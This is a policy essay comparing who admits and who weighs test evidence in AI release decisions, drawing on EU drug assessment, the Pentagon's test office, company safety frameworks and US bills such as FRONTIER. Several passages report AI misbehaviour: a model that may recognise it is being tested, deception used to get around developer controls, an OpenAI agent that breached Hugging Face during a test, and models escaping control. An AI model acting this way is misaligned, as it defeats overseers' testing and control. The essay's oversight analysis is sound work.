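The EU separates grading from deciding more sharply for new medicines. Once a drug is approved for sale, each country decides whether its health service will pay for it. National bodies inform that decision by comparing the drug with existing treatments, a process called health technology assessment. They used to examine the same trials separately, but *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282* (2021) requires them to do the clinical part together.

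The scheme began on 12 January 2025 with new cancer drugs and with gene, cell and tissue therapies. It works as follows:

1. Countries state which patients, existing treatments and health outcomes they need the assessment to cover.
2. The company submits one file of evidence for the whole EU.
3. A national body from one country drafts the report with a co-assessor from another.
4. The company may correct factual or technical errors but may not comment on the results.
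5. A group representing all member states endorses the report. If they can't agree, the report includes the dissenting scientific opinions and the reasons for them.
6. The European Commission checks that everyone followed the procedure and publishes the report.

Under European Union implementing rules, the group must endorse the report within 30 days of the drug's marketing authorisation.

The joint report may describe how the drug's effects compare with those of other treatments and how certain the comparison is, but it may not make value judgments or draw conclusions about the drug's overall clinical added value. For example, the assessors could write that patients lived about three months longer on the new drug than on an existing one, and that this estimate is very uncertain because no trial compared the two directly. They could not add that three months is a worthwhile improvement.

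National bodies must give the report "due consideration" but may reach their own conclusions, according to EUbusiness' *Health technology assessment*. They may not ask the company for evidence it has already submitted at EU level. The European Parliament had wanted to oblige countries to use the joint conclusions, but this "did not survive the negotiations", a source close to it told the trade publication Pink Sheet. Parliament instead won a duty for countries to attach the joint report to their own assessment, which the Council of the EU accepted in 2021, and a duty to report back on how they used it. These duties make the report hard to ignore, even for a national body that disagrees with it.

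The 1983 committee had seen an informal version of this. Scientists from several US agencies wrote a joint assessment of formaldehyde, but the agencies did not all regulate it the same way. The committee considered that reasonable, since agencies can agree on the size of a risk and still have different grounds for acting.

The first joint report covered tovorafenib, a drug for a type of childhood brain tumour. Ireland's National Centre for Pharmacoeconomics (NCPE) wrote it with a German co-assessor. Member states endorsed it on 30 April 2026, according to the NCPE's *Major milestone under the EU HTA Regulation* (2026). The Commission published the report in June with a summary, the company's evidence, and the company's corrections with the assessors' replies, according to Becaris Publishing. Outsiders can therefore see where the company objected and how the assessors responded.

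Barbuto's *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (2026) reports that countries had started 18 joint assessments by 29 June, of which one was complete, 14 were in progress and three had stopped early. The timetable follows each drug's application to go on sale, so one finished report in 17 months is little evidence of how fast the assessors work. Three reports were public by mid-July, when the Beneluxa Initiative welcomed them in its *Beneluxa statement on first Joint Clinical Assessment (JCA) reports* (2026).

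Ireland's assessment of Itvisma, a gene therapy, was the first completed national assessment of a drug that had a joint report. NCPE's *First National Assessment of a drug with an EU Joint Clinical Assessment* credits the joint report with broadening the evidence and providing it earlier. This is encouraging, but it is an easy case because the NCPE had helped to launch the system. A harder test will come when a national body dislikes a joint report's findings.

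The ban on value judgments doesn't remove them all, because someone still has to choose which treatments to compare. A new drug will look better against an outdated treatment than against the best one. The EU deals with this by having the countries that will use the report choose the comparisons before the assessors start. AI executives could similarly tell an assessor which dangers and which kinds of attacker they need to know about, though a developer might then leave out the inconvenient ones.

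### The Pentagon's test office

The closest precedent for AI releases is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees tests of weapons before the armed forces rely on them. As with AI, the organisation that invested in the product also runs many of the tests and wants to use it soon.

Congress created the office in 1983 after failures that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, and has three main powers over major weapons:

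- The armed forces can't start operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions, until the director approves the test plan.
- After the tests, the director reports whether they were adequate and whether they showed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
- The Pentagon can't decide to move from limited to full production until the director has submitted this report and the defence committees in Congress have received it.

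The director can't stop the secretary from ordering production of a weapon that the director considers ineffective, but Congress receives the director's opinion before funding it. The director also reports the results of poor tests, sending them to the secretary and Congress with a rating of "inadequate", much as an AI release file would include the entry "not measured".

An AI developer could copy this sequence. An assessor would approve the test plan, the developer could give the model to a few trusted customers, and the general release would wait until the board had the assessor's report. The analogy is imperfect because even a limited release can do harm if someone steals the model or a trusted customer misuses it.

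On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified them by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work, which it blamed for slowing the delivery of weapons. DefenseScoop reported that the order limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The order also ended the office's contractor support.

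The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its table shows 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Senator Warren's letter quotes a higher starting figure of 126 from the same audit. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons.

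The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They warned that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The cut in posts and the loss of data access are facts, but the warning is a prediction from officials who have lost colleagues and so have an interest in describing the cuts as dangerous. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

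Some programmes may avoid the office's oversight. The Pentagon has a faster purchasing route for weapons it wants within a few years, and as of February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts using it, according to Senator Warren's letter. Staff feared that the armed forces could choose this route to avoid some tests. Congress also asked the office to report on how the cuts had affected its work, but by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

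On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine details from them into profiles of American weaknesses (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). The danger is plausible, but many of the reports had been public for years, and POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has put copies online. The restriction probably inconveniences American voters more than it does a foreign intelligence service that had already saved the reports.

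The cuts left the director's legal powers in place, but the office still had to approve plans and write reports with far fewer people. A law creating an AI assessor would therefore need to protect its staffing, its access to data and its right to publish, and define which models it covers. Even that might not be enough. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request an adequate budget for the office, but Senator Warren and her colleagues argue in their letter that the Pentagon is not complying.

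### Grading compared with exclusion

Grading is more transparent than exclusion as long as somebody publishes the grades. Later readers can see both the original result and the assessor's complaint, so they can decide that the assessor was wrong. When a gatekeeper excludes a result, readers may learn only that it existed. But if the assessor's superior controls publication, the superior can remove this advantage, as the withdrawn weapons reports show. The US government's own AI testers have been unable to publish their assessments since June 2026.

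Grading can also be faster. A gatekeeper has to rule on a result before the executives see it, while an assessor can work alongside them and revise a grade as evidence arrives. The EU's joint assessments run in parallel with the review that decides whether a drug can go on sale. Grading saves less time if the decision has to wait for the assessor's report, as it does at the Pentagon, but without that requirement a developer in a hurry can launch before reading the report. For a new frontier model, a fixed wait of a few weeks seems worth it to make sure the report arrives in time.

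The main weakness of grading is that executives can ignore the grades. In the earlier example, where one test in five was worthless, a gatekeeper raised the average value of a test from 0.15 to 0.21. Suppose an equally skilled assessor instead gives a low grade to the tests that the gatekeeper would exclude. If executives take the grades seriously, they get a second opinion on each low-graded test and keep the sound ones. This raises the average value to 0.23, but it stays at 0.15 if executives ignore the grades.

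On these figures, grading beats exclusion if executives ignore low grades less than about 29% of the time. If they already think the model is probably safe and would release it untested, the threshold rises to about 77%, because they then lose less by believing a worthless test. The calculation favors grading because it assumes that second opinions are free and always right.

Executives are less likely to ignore a grade if they have to respond to it. The EU makes national bodies report how they used a joint assessment, and the 1983 committee wanted agencies to show that they had considered their reviewers' criticism. A similar rule could require a developer's leadership to explain in writing why it relied on any test the assessor graded as poor. A determined executive could still ignore the grade, but the board, a regulator or a court could examine the explanation.

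Grades can also conceal value judgments. In the earlier example, executives should release a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 4.8%. Suppose an assessor puts that chance at 3% if attackers can get little more out of the model than the testers did, and at 8% if they can get much more. Reporting only the 3% in effect approves the release, and reporting only the 8% in effect blocks it, even though the assessor has no formal power over the decision. Gatekeepers make similar judgments when they decide how sound a test must be, but an exclusion is easier to recognize as a decision than a grade, which can be mistaken for a measurement.

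The 1983 report suggested settling such choices through a consistent policy, with exceptions based on science. The National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) explains that the choices would then not depend on individual assessors or on managers who wanted a particular outcome. Where no policy exists yet, as for most AI evaluations, the assessor can report both the 3% and the 8%, explain the assumption behind each, and leave the executives to defend the one they choose.

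## Who admits and who weighs in AI release decisions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on how test results lead to a release decision. Several bills in Congress would give outsiders part of that decision, and the European Union already has a law on such decisions. All of these arrangements name somebody to judge the evidence as a whole, but hardly any say who rules on whether a particular result counts, so whoever compiles the evidence usually decides that.

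### Inside the companies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. The teams that test a model write one report on its capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group decides whether the model has reached a threshold such as "High" or "Critical", or whether it needs deeper testing first. It then judges the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

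The Safety Advisory Group therefore judges both whether the tests are good enough and what their results mean. It can in effect refuse to rely on a weak result by asking for deeper testing. But it works from the testing teams' reports, and the framework has no rule on when those teams may leave a result out.

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company now writes a risk report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, how they could cause harm and how much risk remains after safeguards. Staff review the report, and for some highly capable models the policy also requires outside experts to read a full or nearly full version and publish their criticism. These experts are assessors, since they can object to Anthropic's reasoning but can't remove a test from the report or stop a release.

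The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before an external launch. The framework gives outsiders no vote, and it too lacks rules on which evaluations are admissible.

Outside reviewers have sometimes disagreed in public with a company's reading of the evidence. In March 2026, about a month after Claude Opus 4.6 was released, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it gave less weight to the alignment tests on which the report partly relied, because the model's ability to recognize that it was being tested might have weakened them.

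Apollo Research's doubts about GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, concerned different tests from the ones OpenAI cited in favour of release, so they didn't directly contradict OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI published Apollo's view and released the model. Under either company's policy, a reviewer who thinks a test is worthless can only try to persuade the people who want to use it.

### State laws

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outsiders were involved. Legislators removed a requirement for an annual independent audit from the bill before passing it. No state official approves a release, and the law does not specify which results count.

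New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

A published framework lets outsiders check whether a company kept its promises, but the tests it describes can still be worthless, as can those in a report that meets the STREAM standard.

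### FRONTIER: approving methods in advance

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies its strictest duties to "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each must retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government.

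Section 3 puts a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of licences. An applicant submits a plan describing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The Under Secretary may license the applicant only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and must revoke the licence if new technology makes the methods obsolete. Expert panels can advise on both decisions.

This is the closest the bill comes to an admissibility ruling. It has the same advantage as the Human Studies Review Board's early look at pesticide research plans. But approving a method doesn't show that somebody used it properly. An official who approves a virology test in January can't know that its questions will leak in June. Two IVOs could also hold licences for different methods, so one could count a score that the other would ignore.

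The bill has no procedure for a dispute over a single result. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments and could include grounds for excluding a test, but the bill does not require such grounds.

Section 4 leaves the release decision with the developer. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them and uses the results to decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally. By the time of release, it must also publish each catastrophic risk assessment it carried out under the framework, with the results. This would make it harder to report only the best of five runs, but the developer might still leave out tests it ran outside the framework.

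The same section requires a yearly third-party audit. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and whether the developer substantially complied with its own framework. This is a narrower job than the IVO's, which is to judge whether the framework itself is adequate.

### FRONTIER: one body selects and weighs

Under section 5, an IVO decides whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Section 2 defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

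The IVO therefore proposes the tests, chooses which materials to review and draws the overall conclusion. If it finds that the questions in a cybersecurity test had leaked, sets the score aside, and judges the remaining evidence reassuring, it has both decided which evidence counts and weighed it. Its report must describe the materials, the methods and any limits on its access, and its lead partner must certify that the report omits nothing material. But the bill doesn't require the IVO to list the results it set aside or explain why. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to reproduce the findings, but would need some reason to suspect a problem.

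Under the definition, the IVO also makes a value judgment that the EU forbids its medicines assessors to make. In the worked example, release made sense if the chance that the model was dangerous was below 4.8%. An IVO that valued the benefits half as highly would set the limit at about 2.4%. Two IVOs could therefore accept the same tests, agree that a model has a 3% chance of being dangerous, and reach opposite conclusions about releasing it.

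An unfavourable conclusion starts an exchange of documents:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will carry out the recommended fixes.
3. The IVO has 7 days to give its opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
4. The developer sends the Under Secretary a summary, including that opinion, within 30 days of receiving the report.

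Sending the report to both at once prevents the developer from softening it first. But none of these steps delays a release, and the reports aren't timed to releases. The IVO must report at least every six months, so a developer that launches a model every two months could release two between reports. The IVO must also file a supplement within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and the Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment, for example after a substantial modification to a model.

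### FRONTIER: from a warning to an order

An IVO that decides a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as an autonomous cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The 72 hours begin when the IVO makes this decision, and the bill sets no deadline for making it.

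Only the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, under section 8. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. An IVO's referral doesn't bind the Secretary, who can also act without one. The Secretary therefore weighs the evidence afresh and could reject the IVO's conclusion or rely on a test that the IVO had set aside.

Suppose an IVO makes its determination on 1 March. The longest path to a final order could run as follows:

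| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Deadline for the IVO's referral |
| 5 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 15 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 14 April | Deadline for the Secretary's ruling after the hearing |
| 18 April | The Secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional one would lapse |
| 17 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

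A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary may issue it without a technical assessment, and may skip advance notice if the danger is too imminent. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that states its factual basis and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a final order also requires a technical assessment that applies them. This creates a perverse incentive not to publish methods, since publishing them adds a requirement for final orders.

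At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and bears the burden of demonstrating that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define "adequate" or limit what evidence the Secretary may use. The Secretary also chooses any hearing officer and makes the final determination, so the same official defends the order and rules on it. The separation rules in the Administrative Procedure Act probably wouldn't help, because FRONTIER calls for a hearing without using the words "on the record".

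A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order, but only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. No court can review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims, so a provisional order that lapsed after 45 days without a final one might never get ordinary review. This seems tolerable in a real emergency, but 45 days is a long time in this industry, and a mistaken order could erase most of a developer's lead over a competitor.

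The government has the burden of proof, so a model stays on sale if a gatekeeper excludes the only result suggesting that it is dangerous. Excluding the only reassuring result does not harm the developer comparably, because the developer does not have to prove that the model is safe.

FRONTIER would also make section 8 the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This seems meant to prevent a repeat of the June restrictions on Anthropic, which MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes. But an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping American technology out of foreign hands, might still be able to use export controls.

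### The bills of November and December

The July text would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. An earlier draft had similar but broader limits on states. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its override of state laws made it harmful overall.

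On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by 29 November. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

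Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. IVOs would do the testing, as under FRONTIER, but a new regulator in the Commerce Department would make the final decision. This separates testing from approval, but not necessarily admitting evidence from weighing it, and Hashim and colleagues don't mention any ruling on whether an IVO's test counts.

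Requiring approval also changes which mistakes are dangerous. An applicant for a licence normally has to show that it qualifies, so a model with an unmeasured danger would be held back under MONITOR but would stay on sale under FRONTIER. A gatekeeper who wrongly excluded a reassuring test would delay a safe product, and the developer would have a strong reason to repeat the test. Wrongly excluding evidence of danger would still be dangerous if enough reassuring evidence remained for approval.

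Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy is the only Republican of the three. Their discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as public release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

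An evaluator who works inside the company has a better chance of noticing a discarded run than one who receives a finished report. Placing evaluators there addresses selective reporting more directly than anything in FRONTIER. But the government would then run the tests, set the standard and decide whether to block the model. A developer that thought a test had wrongly flagged a harmless model as dangerous would need someone uninvolved in those steps to hear its complaint. The account by Hashim and colleagues does not mention such a person.

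SAFE is also slow. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. FRONTIER's July timetable may be no faster. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a very large developer must hire an IVO within a year of the first suitable one getting a licence. If the rules took the full 180 days, a developer could wait about 18 months to hire an IVO, even if the government licensed one immediately afterwards.

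### Release by default

Another bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Developers would give the NSA access to a model and information about their own safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

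However, the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it also counts a missing test as a pass. An understaffed agency would miss the most deadlines when many developers were launching at once. A better rule might let the developer release the model to a limited group after the deadline, but delay the full release until somebody has run the missing tests.

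Other proposals divide the work less precisely. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write the standards. Government and independent experts would test models, and independent auditors would verify that developers met the standards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run the tests and would bar developers from deploying a model without complying, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

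### Definitions that act as exclusion rules

Although these bills contain little about admissibility, some of their definitions have an effect similar to admissibility rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident. The incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had breached Hugging Face. But that breach might not have qualified, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

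FRONTIER contains a narrower exclusion than the Kill Switch Act. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. This is sensible because testers who set out to provoke deception will often find some, and the government doesn't need an urgent report each time. But the results can still be important evidence about the model, and should reach the people deciding on release by another route. FRONTIER's transparency reports might provide one, but there is no obvious alternative route for the evidence that the Kill Switch Act excludes.

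FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form. A high score on a biology test of textbook questions would therefore prove little under the bill. Like a court's relevance rule, this exclusion concerns whether a result bears on the legal question.

### A judge as the last step

Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill in the autumn of 2026. Registered outside evaluators would review developers and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, published by CNA. Only the judge could order a suspension. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon,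 a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

This proposal comes closest of the American ones to separating the roles. The evaluators find the danger, the department argues the case, and a judge who works for neither decides. The judge would also apply existing rules on expert evidence, although courts often relax those rules for urgent requests. But the same judge would both decide which evidence to admit and weigh it, as in any trial without a jury, and in the experiments described earlier, judges were poor at spotting flaws in a study.

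The stronger objection is that the draft arguably leaves the government less able to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Hashim (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and also argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER. Bullock also considered it weaker than FRONTIER, but called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done. Because Anthropic would itself be subject to the law, the requirement that the government win in court before it can act deserves close scrutiny.

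Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the outline includes independent testing, evaluators with "employee-like access" and government authority to block unsafe models. Companies would also assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.

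### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not require approval before a release. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate those models and reduce the risks. A code of practice from July 2025, which most of the large American developers have signed, explains how. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, then sends a report on the model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

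Of these arrangements, the code comes closest to setting admission criteria. Under it, evaluations should measure what they claim to measure, apply outside the test setting and be reproducible. Testers should also try about as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. A gatekeeper could use these criteria to reject the light biology test. But the developer applies them to its own work, and the code doesn't require it to exclude tests that fail them from the risk assessment. The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified.

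Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the developer's documents don't show whether it has complied or to investigate a systemic risk. It can then ask the developer to fix problems or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. EU courts can review the Commission's decisions.

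A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can issue a "qualified alert", which may lead the Commission to open an evaluation. The panel can't exclude a developer's test or order a withdrawal, but unlike the Human Studies Review Board, it can warn of a danger on its own initiative.

The Commission combines the two roles, because it decides which evidence to gather in its own evaluations and what that evidence shows. Unlike a company that does both, it doesn't profit from the launch, but it is at a disadvantage on timing because its main powers work best on models that people are already using.

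### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters of licensed private verifiers base their case on the speed of AI development. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argued in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that trying to write perfect rules and keep them fixed won't work. He wants a competitive market of verifiers that are accountable for real-world outcomes. Dean Ball had proposed a related scheme in 2025, the year he joined the Foundation for American Innovation. Government-approved private bodies would set standards and check that developers met them, and developers who joined voluntarily would get protection from some lawsuits.

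In 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a precursor to this idea called "regulatory markets" for AI. Governments would set the outcomes they wanted, and companies would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators that competed to achieve them.

Competition between verifiers has an advantage in deciding which evaluations to admit. A single official gatekeeper that approved SWE-bench Verified would have put its faults into every release file, while rival verifiers could have tried other tests and exposed them. FRONTIER supports such competition by letting each applicant propose its own methods. It also puts an IVO's licence at risk if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix.

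But competition helps only if the better verifier wins, and the developer chooses which one to hire. The payment and conflict-of-interest rules are relevant here, but they can't create demand for a strict verifier. The market would also be tiny. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and points out that a private assessment industry would have to start from nothing. FRONTIER's drafters evidently had doubts too, because section 7 requires a yearly government report on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent of the industry.

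### The case for government testing

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. Gottheimer adds that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances matter most for the worst dangers. A government laboratory can compare a model's bomb-making advice with classified knowledge of what works, but a private verifier can't.

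A coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wants the government to set at least the standards. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own safety rules. They also asked for mandatory, independent auditing, which a private verifier could provide if the government wrote the standards.

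Government testers may lack the capacity to evaluate models properly. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that one federal blueprint's testing requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. An understaffed agency either delays every model or tests them superficially. Government testers are also exposed to political pressure, as the ban on CAISI publishing its assessments shows.

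The government could test for the few dangers that take secret knowledge to assess and leave the rest to licensed verifiers. It could also repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests, which would show who had accepted weak evidence. FRONTIER's power to order a repeat assessment is a start, but under the July text a licensed IVO carries out that assessment, not the government's own testers.

### The case against approval checkpoints

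Opponents of mandatory approval accept that models need testing but don't want a release to wait for an official's permission. They argue that officials get blamed if a model they approved causes harm, but rarely if they delay a safe and useful one. Officials may therefore ask for more evidence than the risk justifies, and small companies can't wait as long for approval as large ones.

A second argument against requiring approval concerns discretion. In August 2026 five Democratic senators, including Schiff, complained that the administration's "black-box" process made American models look unreliable and could push customers towards Chinese ones. Their complaint is good evidence against the improvised approvals of June but weaker evidence against approval in general, since the senators wanted Congress to create a predictable framework and Schiff later proposed a licensing law.

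The best argument against requiring a check at release is that release is often the wrong time for it. The model in the Hugging Face breach had not been released, and other faults appear only after millions of people start using a product. A check at launch would miss both, while FRONTIER's IVOs would also examine internal use and keep monitoring after launch. This is a reason to add checks before and after launch, but it doesn't justify skipping the check at launch, particularly when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and can't recall them.

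The dispute over checkpoints is mostly about who can block a release, and it leaves open who decides which evidence counts. A licensing agency, an IVO or a company could each give that job to a separate body without changing who makes the final decision.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who decides that a result counts | Who weighs the file | Who can block release | Who can overrule that decision |
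|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing teams and the Safety Advisory Group; no exclusion rule | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | Leadership | The board |
| Anthropic | Company staff; outside reviewers may object | Company leadership | Company leadership | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Company staff; no exclusion rule | Internal governance body | Internal governance body | Nobody outside the company |
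| California's SB 53 | The developer; the law is silent | The developer | The developer | No state official before release |
| FRONTIER, July text | The IVO, using methods the Under Secretary approved; silent on single results | The IVO, then the Secretary if there is an emergency | The developer, or the Secretary in an emergency | A federal court, for final orders |
| MONITOR | IVOs run the tests; no separate ruling described | Commerce Department regulator | Commerce Department regulator | Courts, under ordinary administrative law |
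| SAFE, discussion draft | Government evaluators run the tests; no separate ruling described | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Courts, under ordinary administrative law |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA; no separate ruling described | The NSA | The NSA, until its deadline passes | Courts, under ordinary administrative law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, then a judge | Commerce Department, then the judge | The developer, or the judge | A higher court |
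| EU AI Act and code | The developer, using the code's criteria; the Commission in its own evaluations | The developer, then the Commission if it investigates | The developer; the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | EU courts |

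## When shared incentives undo the separation

Two bodies can make the same mistakes as one if they share incentives. If a developer pays both the body that decides which evaluations count and the body that weighs them, or if one manager can dismiss staff at either, a flawed result that suits the first body will probably suit the second too. FRONTIER, MONITOR and Anthropic's draft bill all have an outside evaluator act before a government official or a judge. How much protection the extra step adds depends on which incentives the two share.

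### Four kinds of independence

Bodies can be independent of each other, and of the developer, in several ways:

- Structural independence means that neither body can give the other orders, and no common superior can overrule or abolish both.
- Financial independence means that a body's income doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill or on what the body finds.
- Informational independence means that a body can examine the evidence itself, without relying on a summary from the developer or the other body.
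- Career independence means that the staff don't need the developer, or the manager in charge of the launch, for a promotion or their next job.

A body can have some of these without the others. The Pentagon's test office can report directly to Congress, but its staff lost access to test data for a time. A developer's internal safety team may be able to read every log, but the company pays the team's salaries.

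A shared deadline can also make two bodies fail together, even if different people pay them. If both must finish by Friday, both will be tempted to skip slow checks, such as rerunning a hacking test with a larger budget.

### How often both bodies miss the same flaw

Suppose the gatekeeper and the weigher each miss 20% of reassuring but unsound results. If their mistakes are independent, the weigher misses 20% of what the gatekeeper missed, so 4% of the unsound results get past both.

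If their mistakes are correlated, more get through. For a miss rate *p* and a correlation *r*, the chance that both miss the same result is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If the correlation *r* is 0, the weigher is equally likely to miss a result whether or not the gatekeeper missed it. If *r* is 1, they always miss the same results. When *p* is 20% and *r* is 0.5, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or a 12% chance that both miss a result. When *r* is 1, the chance is 20%, the same as with only one body.

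The opposite mistake is to discard a sound warning. A warning affects the decision only if both bodies keep it. If each body wrongly discards 10% of sound warnings and their mistakes are independent, both keep 81% of them and the other 19% are lost.

| Arrangement | Unsound reassuring results that get through | Sound warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 10% |
| Two bodies, correlation 0 | 4% | 19% |
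| Two bodies, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Two bodies, correlation 1 | 20% | 10% |

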